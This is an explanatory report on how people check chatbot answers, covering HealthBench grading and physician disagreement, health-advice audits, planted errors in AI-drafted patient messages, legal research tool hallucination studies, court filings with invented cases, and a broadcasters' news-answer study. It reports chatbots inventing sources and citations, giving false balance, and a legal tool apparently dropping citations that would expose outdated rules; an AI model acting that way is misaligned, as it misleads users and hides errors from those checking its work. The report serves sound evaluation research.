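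In 2023, the same thing happened with AI text. The question-and-answer site Quora displayed an OpenAI model's answer that eggs can be melted, and Google's search engine showed it above the ordinary results. A rater checking whether eggs melt would have found apparent confirmation there. Most people know enough about eggs to be suspicious, but they would probably not suspect a wrong filing deadline or a wrong interval between two doses.

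Pages that copy a chatbot's claim are not evidence that it is true. Suppose a rater thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, which means odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that an ordinary page is three times as likely to contain the claim if it is true as if it is false. Finding one such page raises the odds to 12 to 1, or 92%. Three independent pages raise them to 4 × 3³ = 108 to 1, or more than 99%. But if all three pages copied the claim from the chatbot, they would contain it whether or not it was true, so the odds should stay at 4 to 1.

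Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed more than five million web pages collected since 2019. They estimate that about 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of main text contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share had been rising by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025. Their estimate corrects for AI detectors' errors.

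Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) gives a much lower figure. Pew ran about 490,000 English-language pages through one of the same detectors and found signs of AI writing on about 10% of those from July 2026. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* (2026) notes that the share was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's launch. Pew did not correct for detector errors, but the gap is wide enough to treat both overall estimates as rough.

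Where AI text appears matters more to a rater than how much there is in total. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. They found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, and on 27.5% of pages in the bottom group, which is mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. A rater who checks a drug dose on a government health site therefore runs less risk of relying on AI text than one who looks up an obscure supplement or a small-town event, for which sites in the bottom group may be the only sources.

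Allaham and Diakopoulos came closer to measuring what a person checking facts would see. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools and ran the text of the cited pages through a detector. It flagged about 16% of the 19,154 pages they could read. The share was 7.3% for ChatGPT, 9.4% for Perplexity, 14.7% for Gemini and 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot.

These figures are probably underestimates. The detector flagged none of 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%. Two pages with the same answer are therefore less likely than they used to be to have independent authors. The share does not measure how many of the pages were wrong, since plenty of AI-written text is accurate.

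Raters can't use a detector to determine whether a page got a particular claim from a chatbot. Tracing the claim to its original source works better, such as the court rule that sets the deadline or the trial that tested the dose. Raters can also check pages from before 2020, which can't have copied a recent chatbot but may be out of date. Both methods may be unavailable for claims about new events.

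### Does every claim have a true-or-false verdict?

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) criticised journalists who check political statements. They objected that these fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as if it were one, and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened. They attributed these practices to a mistaken belief that facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation, which would imply that a politician who disagrees with the fact-checker must be lying.

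Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that the two critics had relied on anecdotes and had included outlets that do not check facts regularly or consistently. She argued that fact-checking remains important as long as politicians engage in unambiguous deception. She also found that fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent with one another. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking fact checkers*, report that her sample consisted of political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 American presidential elections, and that research on the subject has produced conflicting results.

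In his rejoinder, *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, Uscinski (2015) answered that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases. He also thought Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or about the causes of social and economic events. Uscinski is right that agreement does not prove accuracy. Fact-checking lacks the independent check available in mathematics, where a computer can easily and reliably confirm every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

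Amazeen's broader point also holds, though. Many errors in chatbot answers concern questions that don't depend on political interpretation, such as whether a Japanese ambulance charges a fee. The low agreement among Aslett and colleagues' fact-checkers does not contradict her result, since they were judging new articles, often from unreliable sites, before anyone else had investigated them. Fact-checkers' consistency seems to depend heavily on which claims they check.

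Splitting chatbot answers into separate claims and letting raters leave a question open already partly address the criticism. Forecasts and claims about causes remain a problem because splitting them does not make them easier to look up.

Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024), in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, suggest that researchers describe such claims by observable features, such as "disputed by fact-checkers" or contrary to a scientific consensus, provided they define consensus. This would also suit raters, who can report that a forecast of sea level lies outside the range in the latest international assessment even if they can't establish whether it is true. Such a label is less informative than a verdict of true or false. A consensus can be mistaken, as it was among heart specialists in the 1980s, and a chatbot's correct prediction of the trial's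 result would have received the same label as a fabrication.

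## How well can doctors check medical answers?

Doctors can judge whether a medical answer fits the patient, notice what it leaves out and estimate how much harm a mistake would do. A web search helps less with these judgments, because a rater usually searches for what the answer contains.

*Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026), a critique of how researchers train and test medical AI, includes an example based on a published case. An 87-year-old woman with heart failure had swollen feet, a weakening heart and trouble keeping up with her pills. She was taking diltiazem for her heart, furosemide to remove fluid, and potassium because her level was low. Kaul and Khurshid put the case to OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinicians that cites medical guidelines. It recommended more furosemide for the swelling and two additional kinds of drug.

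Her real doctor recognised that the diltiazem was causing the swelling and that the furosemide was worsening her low potassium. The doctor replaced the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and switched another drug to a once-daily form so she had fewer pills to take. A rater who looked up "more furosemide for fluid overload" would find plenty of support for it. To object, the rater would have to think to check the side effects of a different drug on her list, which a doctor is much more likely to do. Kaul and Khurshid chose this case to show the weakness of relying on guidelines, so we can't infer from it how often such answers are wrong.

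A doctor who reads a chat transcript can't examine the patient or order a blood test. Doctors also never see what would have happened to a patient without the treatment they chose. Kaul and Khurshid argue that this limits how much doctors can learn about treatments from their own practice. In the 1980s, for example, when a patient died while taking a drug that suppressed irregular heartbeats, heart specialists couldn't tell whether the drug had caused the death.

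### How HealthBench turns doctors' opinions into scores

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations for testing chatbots. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote criteria for judging answers to particular conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets. The answer's score is the total points for those criteria divided by the highest total possible.

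Suppose someone asks how to start taking lisinopril, and a doctor writes three criteria for grading the answer (the points are invented): 5 points for the usual starting dose, 8 for a warning about pregnancy, and −7 for suggesting potassium supplements without a blood test. An answer with only the correct dose earns 5 of 13 points, or 38%. Checking it claim by claim would give it 100%, so the criteria lower its score for leaving out the warning. But an answer with the dose, the warning and the dangerous potassium advice earns 6 of 13, or 46%. Points for good content can offset the penalty for a harmful suggestion, and here they put the dangerous answer first, though a doctor would probably rank it second.

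To test whether GPT-4.1 applies the criteria as doctors would, OpenAI also collected 60,896 judgements from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Nearly every case was judged by exactly two physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases. It quotes OpenAI's own figure for agreement as 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between physicians and GPT-4.1. OpenAI's range is probably lower because it reflects a stricter measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight.

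For fact-checking, the most relevant cases are the 5,105 in which physicians judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. Kaul and Khurshid counted the verdicts:

| | Both doctors: accurate | Doctors disagree | Both doctors: not accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1: accurate | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| GPT-4.1: not accurate | 221 | 208 | 205 |
| Total | 3,396 | 1,258 | 451 |

The two doctors agreed on 75% of these answers, but they would often have agreed by chance because most answers passed. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.26 when calculated from the counts. The error rate is 9% if both doctors must find an error in an answer, and 33% if one is enough.

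GPT-4.1 agreed with an individual doctor 78.5% of the time, slightly more often than the doctors agreed with each other, but it accepted 246 of the 451 answers that both doctors had rejected. If the doctors were right to reject them, it detected 45% of these bad answers. Newer graders may do better.

The doctors could also have been wrong, and the dataset has no other source of truth to check them against. Kaul and Khurshid calculate that the same labels are consistent with GPT-4.1 being right on anywhere from 66% to 100% of the 5,105 answers. Both extremes are unlikely, but the data can't narrow the range.

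### Why the doctors disagreed

Differences in how strict doctors are explain little of their disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas estimated that the doctor's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in all 60,896 labels and the criterion for 15.8%, which left 81.8% for the particular case and chance. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual doctors reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so replacing a few strict or lenient doctors would barely reduce disagreement.

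Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because the same doctor would judge a case differently on another occasion. No physician judged the same case twice, so this share can't be measured. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells, a borderline finding, and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Doctors disagreed about twice as often when the user had left out something important or phrased the question ambiguously. Other physicians had sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. Doctors disagreed on 28.0% of the cases with missing or ambiguous information. They disagreed on 13.4% of those where the only uncertainty was in the medical science, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty.

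The judges were deciding whether an answer met a criterion, and two doctors who favour different treatments can still agree that an answer should have admitted the uncertainty. The results therefore don't show that doctors agree about unsettled medicine. Missing information explains only about 3% of the variation, but a developer can fix that by giving the doctors a fuller account of the patient.

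OpenAI also publishes a smaller set, HealthBench Consensus, with 3,671 conversations. It uses only 34 criteria, each of which several doctors agreed was important for the situation, such as telling someone with signs of an emergency to get help. This protects the score from one doctor's preferences, but doctors can still disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. The doctors who disagreed on 22.5% of cases were applying these same 34. The set also no longer separates models well. The four ChatGPT models in OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) all score between 94% and 96%.

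Critics disagree about whether doctors' criteria should follow official guidance more closely or less. *GAPS* (2025), a rival benchmark that generates its criteria from guidelines, objects that HealthBench has no formal link to the medical evidence, so a "correct" answer may only reflect the opinion of whoever wrote the criterion. Kaul and Khurshid have nearly the opposite worry about HealthBench's successor, HealthBench Professional.

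### HealthBench Professional and the length of answers

HealthBench Professional, from 2026, has 525 conversations started by medical professionals and 1,135 grading criteria. Of the criteria that concern clinical facts or decisions, Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% to a passage in a guideline or similar document. They note that large studies find doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time in practice. They suspect that doctors who write criteria for a test rely on official documents instead of using their full experience.

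The two percentages measure different things, and some departures from guidelines in practice are mistakes. But if the suspicion is right, the criteria contain less of what doctors are hired to contribute. A rater without medical training could look up most of those passages, but would not find in them the advice to reduce the 87-year-old's furosemide.

OpenAI now adjusts the scores on both benchmarks for length. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so a developer could raise a model's score by making it write more, without making it more useful or safer. To measure the effect, OpenAI ran several of its models at different levels of wordiness. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical language model, gives the resulting formula:

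adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2000)

Here s is the original score on a scale from 0 to 1, ℓ is the length of the answer in characters, and c is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional. The adjustment therefore subtracts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for answers below 2,000. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.6 with answers averaging 2,894 characters, which the adjustment reduces to 54.0.

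The length penalty is higher on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult conversations, where it can change which model scores higher. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and scored 25.25 after adjustment, while GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged about 1,700 characters and scored 41.21. Reversing the adjustment gives roughly 41.7 for KMed-31B and 38.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the smaller model ahead.

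Some correction for length is clearly sensible, since doctors write briefly. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, clinicians' answers averaged 94 words, while chatbots typically write 200 to 500. But the formula penalizes a warning about pregnancy as much as a paragraph of padding, unless the warning meets a criterion. It also doesn't measure truth, which OpenAI tests separately.

### "Problematic" does not mean false

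In April 2026, *BMJ Open* published an audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues in which experts judged whole answers. The researchers asked five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions, ten on each of five subjects: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the answers. According to HealthDay (2026), they rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, 30% "somewhat" and 19.6% "highly".

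The figure is weak evidence of how chatbots perform in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately wrote prompts that would push them towards misinformation or harmful advice (Patient Safety Learning, 2026). One prompt, quoted in The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study*, asked how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits, which assumes that it has some. People do ask such questions, so this is a fair test of how chatbots handle false premises, but fewer than half of all health questions contain one.

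The models were also old. Tiller and colleagues tested them in February 2025, and PsyPost lists versions released between November 2022 (ChatGPT 3.5) and December 2024. Companies have since replaced all of them several times.

An answer counted as problematic if it could lead someone without medical training to an ineffective treatment or to harm. Rediff's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Provide Inaccurate Health Advice* (2026) reports that one common fault was false balance, or giving unscientific claims the same standing as scientific ones. For example, a chatbot might answer a question about 5G and cancer with "Some people have raised concerns about 5G, while health agencies consider it safe." A rater who checked each half separately would accept both, because both are true. An expert could still call the answer problematic because it suggests an open scientific dispute. In contrast, an answer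 that gave the wrong year for a vaccine's approval would contain a false claim but be unlikely to hurt anyone.

Rediff's headline turns "problematic" into "inaccurate", an easy mistake to make with such a figure. Rates can differ widely between such categories. In another study, Draelos and colleagues had four chatbots answer patients' requests for medical advice. Between 21.6% and 43.2% of the answers were problematic, depending on the chatbot, but only 5% to 13% were unsafe, according to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*.

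A newer audit of chatbot advice on a wrist injury, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, found at least one inaccurate or misleading statement in eight of 44 answers, but no potentially harmful advice. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave all eight of those answers, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. Each chatbot gave only 11 answers, all about one injury, so this is weak evidence about which one is safest.

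The Tiller audit also found that none of the five chatbots produced a fully accurate list of references, partly because they invented some of the sources. Checking whether an article exists requires no medical judgement. Anyone can search for its title, so having two specialists do it would waste their time.

### Planted errors in messages to patients

HealthBench and the audit record what doctors thought of an answer, but not whether they were right. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment in which Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors for doctors to find. They gave 20 primary care physicians from a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply that the physicians could edit before "sending" it. Four drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful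 omission, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits had dealt with it.

On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one of the 20 addressed the errors in all four. At least 13 physicians missed each error, so the result doesn't depend on one especially difficult draft. Even so, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

Physicians sent 35% to 45% of faulty AI-drafted patient messages unedited and 65% to 75% without an adequate correction, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). They therefore edited roughly three in ten of the faulty drafts without adequately correcting them. A hospital that counted edits as proof of careful review would overestimate how safe its messages were.

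The specialists in *DeepFact* caught more than half of the planted errors, while the physicians in Biro's study caught about a third. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. *DeepFact* asked specialists to decide whether each claim was true, whereas Biro's physicians were answering patients, and a fluent draft looks finished. Four errors and 20 physicians are too few to give a precise rate, and the simulation lacked the interruptions and patient records of a real clinic. Still, a doctor's approval of an AI draft is clearly much weaker evidence of its accuracy than a deliberate check of the facts.

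Doctors seem more sceptical in real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that doctors in pilot projects used few of the AI drafts and nearly always edited those they did use. This is reassuring only if the edits remove the errors, and Biro's results suggest that many edits would not.

Checking properly also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes how Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors and compared AI drafts with real replies. The drafts often introduced errors and irrelevant details or failed to ask a necessary follow-up question, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. Editing a draft could take longer than writing the reply from scratch. Because doctors save time by accepting a draft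 quickly and may lose time by checking it thoroughly, the tool encourages them to check less carefully.

### When official advice conflicts or changes

Medical raters usually treat a drug label or a government health page as conclusive, but this can fail. Kaul and Khurshid describe a 28-year-old woman who had repeated inflammation of the pancreas and one altered copy of the gene involved in cystic fibrosis. Her doctors gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug whose FDA-approved label doesn't cover this use, and the inflammation went away.

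Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a multiple-choice question and had Google's Gemini check the answers against the drug's label, as the makers of one medical benchmark had done. Gemini accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer. When they also gave it the published case report, it chose "effective, with low certainty", which fairly describes what one recovery can show. A drug's label lists the uses a manufacturer may advertise, and doctors often legally prescribe drugs for other uses. A human rater allowed to use only the label could easily make the mistake of accepting "ineffective" too.

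Guidelines also go out of date, because expert committees take years to write them. In another of Kaul and Khurshid's examples, OpenEvidence relied on 2018 guidelines and ignored precise laboratory results that newer sources would have taken into account. A careful rater can look for a newer edition, but the error is harder to catch when the newest official page is wrong.

That happened with America.gov, a chatbot that the White House launched in September 2026 to answer questions using official US government sources. The physician Céline Gounder put 37 questions to it for CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. One was whether newborns should get a hepatitis B vaccine. In December 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had stopped recommending it for every newborn. On 16 March 2026, a federal judge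 paused the change, restoring the earlier recommendation, and the government appealed.

Gounder asked the chatbot about the vaccine in three ways. Each answer recommended the December documents over other sources and omitted the court order. In an earlier answer, the chatbot's stated rule for choosing between sources was to prefer the agency in charge, then the most recent official page. That is a good rule for most questions, and most raters would probably follow it too. A rater who searched competently could open the December page, find that it supported the answer, and mark a false statement about current advice as accurate.

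The best way to check such an answer is to separate claims that sound alike. The CDC's December documents did drop the recommendation, but the claim that it no longer applied in September 2026 is false because of the court order. Doctors have special authority only on a third question, the medical one of whether a particular baby benefits from an early dose. Gounder caught the mistake because she knew about the lawsuit. A doctor who had missed that news might have trusted the CDC's page like anyone else. The correct verdict will change again if the government wins its appeal.

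Official pages can also contradict one another. Since November 2025, one CDC page has stated that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence, while others still report that studies find no link. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ordered the change. America.gov quoted both versions and did not say which was right. Its answer described the CDC's pages accurately, but for a worried parent it had the same false balance that Tiller's experts marked down, since the disagreement is between web pages and not between studies. A doctor who knows the research can tell which version the studies support, but a rater told to trust official sources has no way to choose.

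The chatbot did well on several urgent questions. It told a user with chest pain and a numb left arm to call 911 at once, and gave the Poison Control number first when a toddler had swallowed blood pressure pills. Gounder picked the questions herself, so we can't estimate an error rate from her test.

Another mistake concerned the price of insulin under Medicare Part D, the drug insurance for older Americans. The chatbot said a $35 monthly cap applied only to "participating plans". That was true of a voluntary pilot scheme that began in 2021, but a 2022 law had since extended the cap to every Part D plan. A patient who believed the answer might worry about affording a drug they need to stay alive. A medical degree is little help in spotting this error, because the rater has to know, or find out, that Congress changed the law.

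## How do lawyers and journalists check legal and news answers?

Legal answers often go wrong the way the insulin price answer did, because a new law or court ruling can cancel a rule while the old text stays online. Lawyers therefore have to check that a court case cited by a chatbot exists, that it says what the chatbot claims, and that it is still good law, meaning no later court or legislature has overturned it. Whether the case applies also depends on the jurisdiction.

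### One citation, three checks

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested AI research tools for American lawyers. One answer, from the legal publisher LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, was that police may make a limited search of a car for a wallet if the driver can't produce identification. The answer mentioned *Arturo D.*, in which a court had upheld such a search, and cited *People v. Lopez*, 8 Cal. 5th 353.

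Checking that the cases exist takes a minute or two. The *Lopez* citation refers to page 353 in volume 8 of the fifth series of California's official law reports, and the case is there. If a different case had been on that page, the citation would have been wrong. *Arturo D.* is also real, and the California Supreme Court decided it in 2002. Failing to find a case by name is weaker evidence of an error, because most American decisions come from state trial courts and never reach the main databases, as Reason's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out.

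The lawyer has to read the cases to check whether the answer describes them correctly. *Arturo D.* did uphold a search for identification. *Lopez* describes that rule, so a rater who searched the text for "identification" would find passages that seem to support the answer. The rater would have to read as far as the ruling to learn that the court was rejecting the rule. A court's opinion also sets out facts, older cases and both sides' arguments, which a rater has to separate from the holding, which is what the court decided. In another answer, Westlaw's AI tool reported that a court had recognised players' rights to what they created in the online game *Second Life*. The court had only been describing an announcement by the company being sued.

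Lawyers check whether a case is still good law with a citator, a database that lists later decisions about the case and flags it if courts have overturned it. A citator would not flag *Lopez*, because *Lopez* is the 2019 decision that overturned *Arturo D.* To find the problem, the lawyer has to look up *Arturo D.*, the case the rule came from. Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake about abortion law when it cited a real case that had a positive citator symbol but described a standard the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022.

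The claim about car searches has therefore been false in California since 2019. California rulings don't bind courts in Nevada, so the lawyer would have to start again with Nevada and federal cases for a driver stopped there.

Some answers are harder to check because they leave out the citation. Magesh and colleagues often saw Westlaw's tool state a rule from an overturned case without naming the case. They suspect that the software removes citations to flagged cases after writing the answer. If so, a feature meant to keep bad law out of answers makes it harder for a rater to spot the claims that most need checking.

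### How often legal research tools were wrong

Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Eighty were general legal questions, some from practice bar exams, and 70 had answers that depended on the place or date. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test so that they could not later pick the ones the tools got wrong.

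Graders with legal expertise first coded each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They then coded the correct answers by their sources. Suppose a tool correctly answers that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage:

- If it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right, the answer is grounded.
- If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, the answer is misgrounded.
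- If it cites nothing, the answer is ungrounded.

The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it was ungrounded or a refusal. A true statement that cites the wrong case is therefore a hallucination, and so is a statement that relies on an overturned case, even if the tool quotes the case accurately.

A fourth person regraded 48 answers using only the written rules, without seeing the first grades. The two sets of grades matched on 41 answers (85.4%), with a kappa of 0.77. The doctors who judged factual accuracy for HealthBench had a kappa of about 0.26. The tasks were different, and 48 answers is a small sample, but detailed written rules probably helped the lawyers agree.

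| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages. In the second-to-last column, Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI, mainly because it so often gave no usable answer.

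Westlaw's tool also wrote longer answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single error made an answer count as a hallucination. At Lexis+ AI's error rate per word, about 26% of Westlaw's answers would have contained an error. By this rough estimate, length accounts for about half of the gap between their hallucination rates.

The tools also failed in different ways. Reasoning errors, such as misreading a relevant case, contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, and a lawyer would catch many of these errors by reading the case. For Lexis+ AI, the most common causes were finding the wrong documents (47%) and relying on a source that did not apply (38%), such as one from the wrong jurisdiction or one that a court had overturned.

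### The companies' objections and later tests

Magesh and colleagues report that when LexisNexis released a second version of its tool in 2024, it promised only that the linked citations would be free of hallucinations. That is true if "free of hallucinations" means only that each link leads to a real document. But a tool that cited the same famous case in reply to every question would meet this standard, and so does the answer about car searches.

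Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool before the first version of the study, then granted access after the results came out. The company reported accuracy of about 90% in its own tests, which were based on how customers use the tool. The two results could both be right, because Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and stress that their rates are not estimates for everyday use. They tested whether searching a legal database had eliminated hallucinations, as some of the companies' advertising suggested, and found that it had not.

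The published version appeared in 2025, but the tests ran from March to May 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the companies have since updated their products. The rates are now more useful for showing what kinds of error to look for than for choosing a tool.

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) summarises several later tests. In July 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI found that three legal tools (Alexi, Midpage and Counsel Stack) answered 78% to 81% of questions accurately, compared with 80% for ChatGPT with web search and 69% for lawyers. The test didn't include Lexis+ AI or Westlaw, so it doesn't show whether they had improved. Accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on questions that required comparing the law across all 50 states. Given the lawyers' score, a lawyer's unaided answer is clearly not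 a safe standard for judging whether other legal answers are correct.

In another study, researchers gave general chatbots from 2024 the same legal situations, changing only the city. The chatbots hallucinated in 45% of answers about Los Angeles, 55% about London and 61% about Sydney. Raters therefore have the most reason to check answers about smaller places, where the law may also be harder to find.

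### Court filings that nobody checked

In 2023, a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Looking up any of those cases would have revealed the problem. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts around the world have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-invented material, most of them about people without a lawyer.

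The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-hallucinated material. He also includes some in which AI use was suspected but not confirmed. The database had 712 entries at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the legal software company Vaquill. That is about five new entries a day, although some may be older decisions that he found later. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected or confirmed cases by late October, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

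The true number is certainly higher, since judges and opponents miss some invented citations and judges don't mention all the ones they notice. The database shows that people often skip even the quickest check, but we can't calculate an error rate from it because nobody knows how many filings involve AI.

Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) breaks down the roughly 1,800 cases in the database by July. About 1,500 involved invented cases, 750 misrepresented real ones and 500 contained false quotations. Only around 45 involved outdated advice or repealed laws, and a filing could fall into several categories. In the legal research tools, by contrast, sources that did not apply contributed to between 23% and 38% of hallucinations. This is partly because people in the database mostly used general chatbots, which are more likely to invent a case. Courts also probably catch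 far fewer of the subtler errors, since an opponent can spot an invented case in a minute but an overturned rule may go unnoticed.

Finding an error doesn't help if nobody checks the correction. In one Louisiana case, a law clerk found invented quotations in a draft that a lawyer wrote with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI.

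Some courts now explicitly require checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new American court rule requiring people who file documents to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The quoted words don't cover whether the authorities are still good law, but a lawyer's general duty of competence already does.

### How journalists rated news answers

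Journalists can often compare an answer with a story that their own organisation published, though they have no citator for news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC made such comparisons in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the largest published human check of news answers. In that study, 271 journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

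The broadcasters put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. They chose questions that audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" In each prompt, they told the assistant to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible.

Journalists rated each answer on five criteria:

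- whether its facts and quotations were accurate;
- whether the sources supported its claims;
- whether it separated opinion from fact;
- whether it added opinions that the broadcaster had not expressed;
- whether it gave enough context for a reader who did not know the subject.

For each criterion, they chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

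Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). The last column below excludes inaccurate quotations and is calculated from the published counts.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
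| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the most answers with significant issues (76%) but the fewest with significant factual errors. Its main problem was sources that were missing, wrong or impossible to verify. This is a real fault, since readers can't easily check an answer without sources, but they could easily take the 76% figure to mean that three-quarters of its answers were false. When the broadcasters counted inaccurate quotations as well as factual errors, each of the four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of its answers.

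Many of the errors were out-of-date facts. Three assistants named Francis as pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in the same answer that gave the date he died. The assistants also often gave flawed answers to questions about developing events, which are hard for any rater to check. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant issues other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

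### How consistent and how neutral were the journalists?

To hold 271 journalists working in 14 languages to a common standard, the organisers gave them written and video instructions, with examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" issues. They hid the assistants' names and dated each answer so that journalists would judge it by the facts at that time. A team at each broadcaster then checked that every significant issue was supported by evidence and correctly classified, and compared similar cases. A central team reviewed the data again.

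These checks probably removed many false alarms but did less to catch errors the journalists had missed, because the teams concentrated on problems that a journalist had already reported. The published method doesn't describe two journalists rating the same answer independently, so there is no agreement figure to compare with the lawyers' 0.77. Some of the differences between countries may come from how strict their journalists were.

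The journalists' knowledge of their own reporting helped them notice errors that an outsider would probably accept. ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had begun during the appeal. A BBC journalist called the mistake unfair to the police and likely to lead to a complaint.

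But the broadcasters were also judging products that compete with them for audiences. The report calls for regulators to act and for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work, and bad results strengthen that case. Hiding the assistants' names prevented bias against a particular assistant, but the reviewers still knew that the answers came from AI. Including some unlabeled summaries by human journalists would have been a useful test. The bias probably matters more for judgments of context and tone than for errors such as a wrong date, which anyone can verify.

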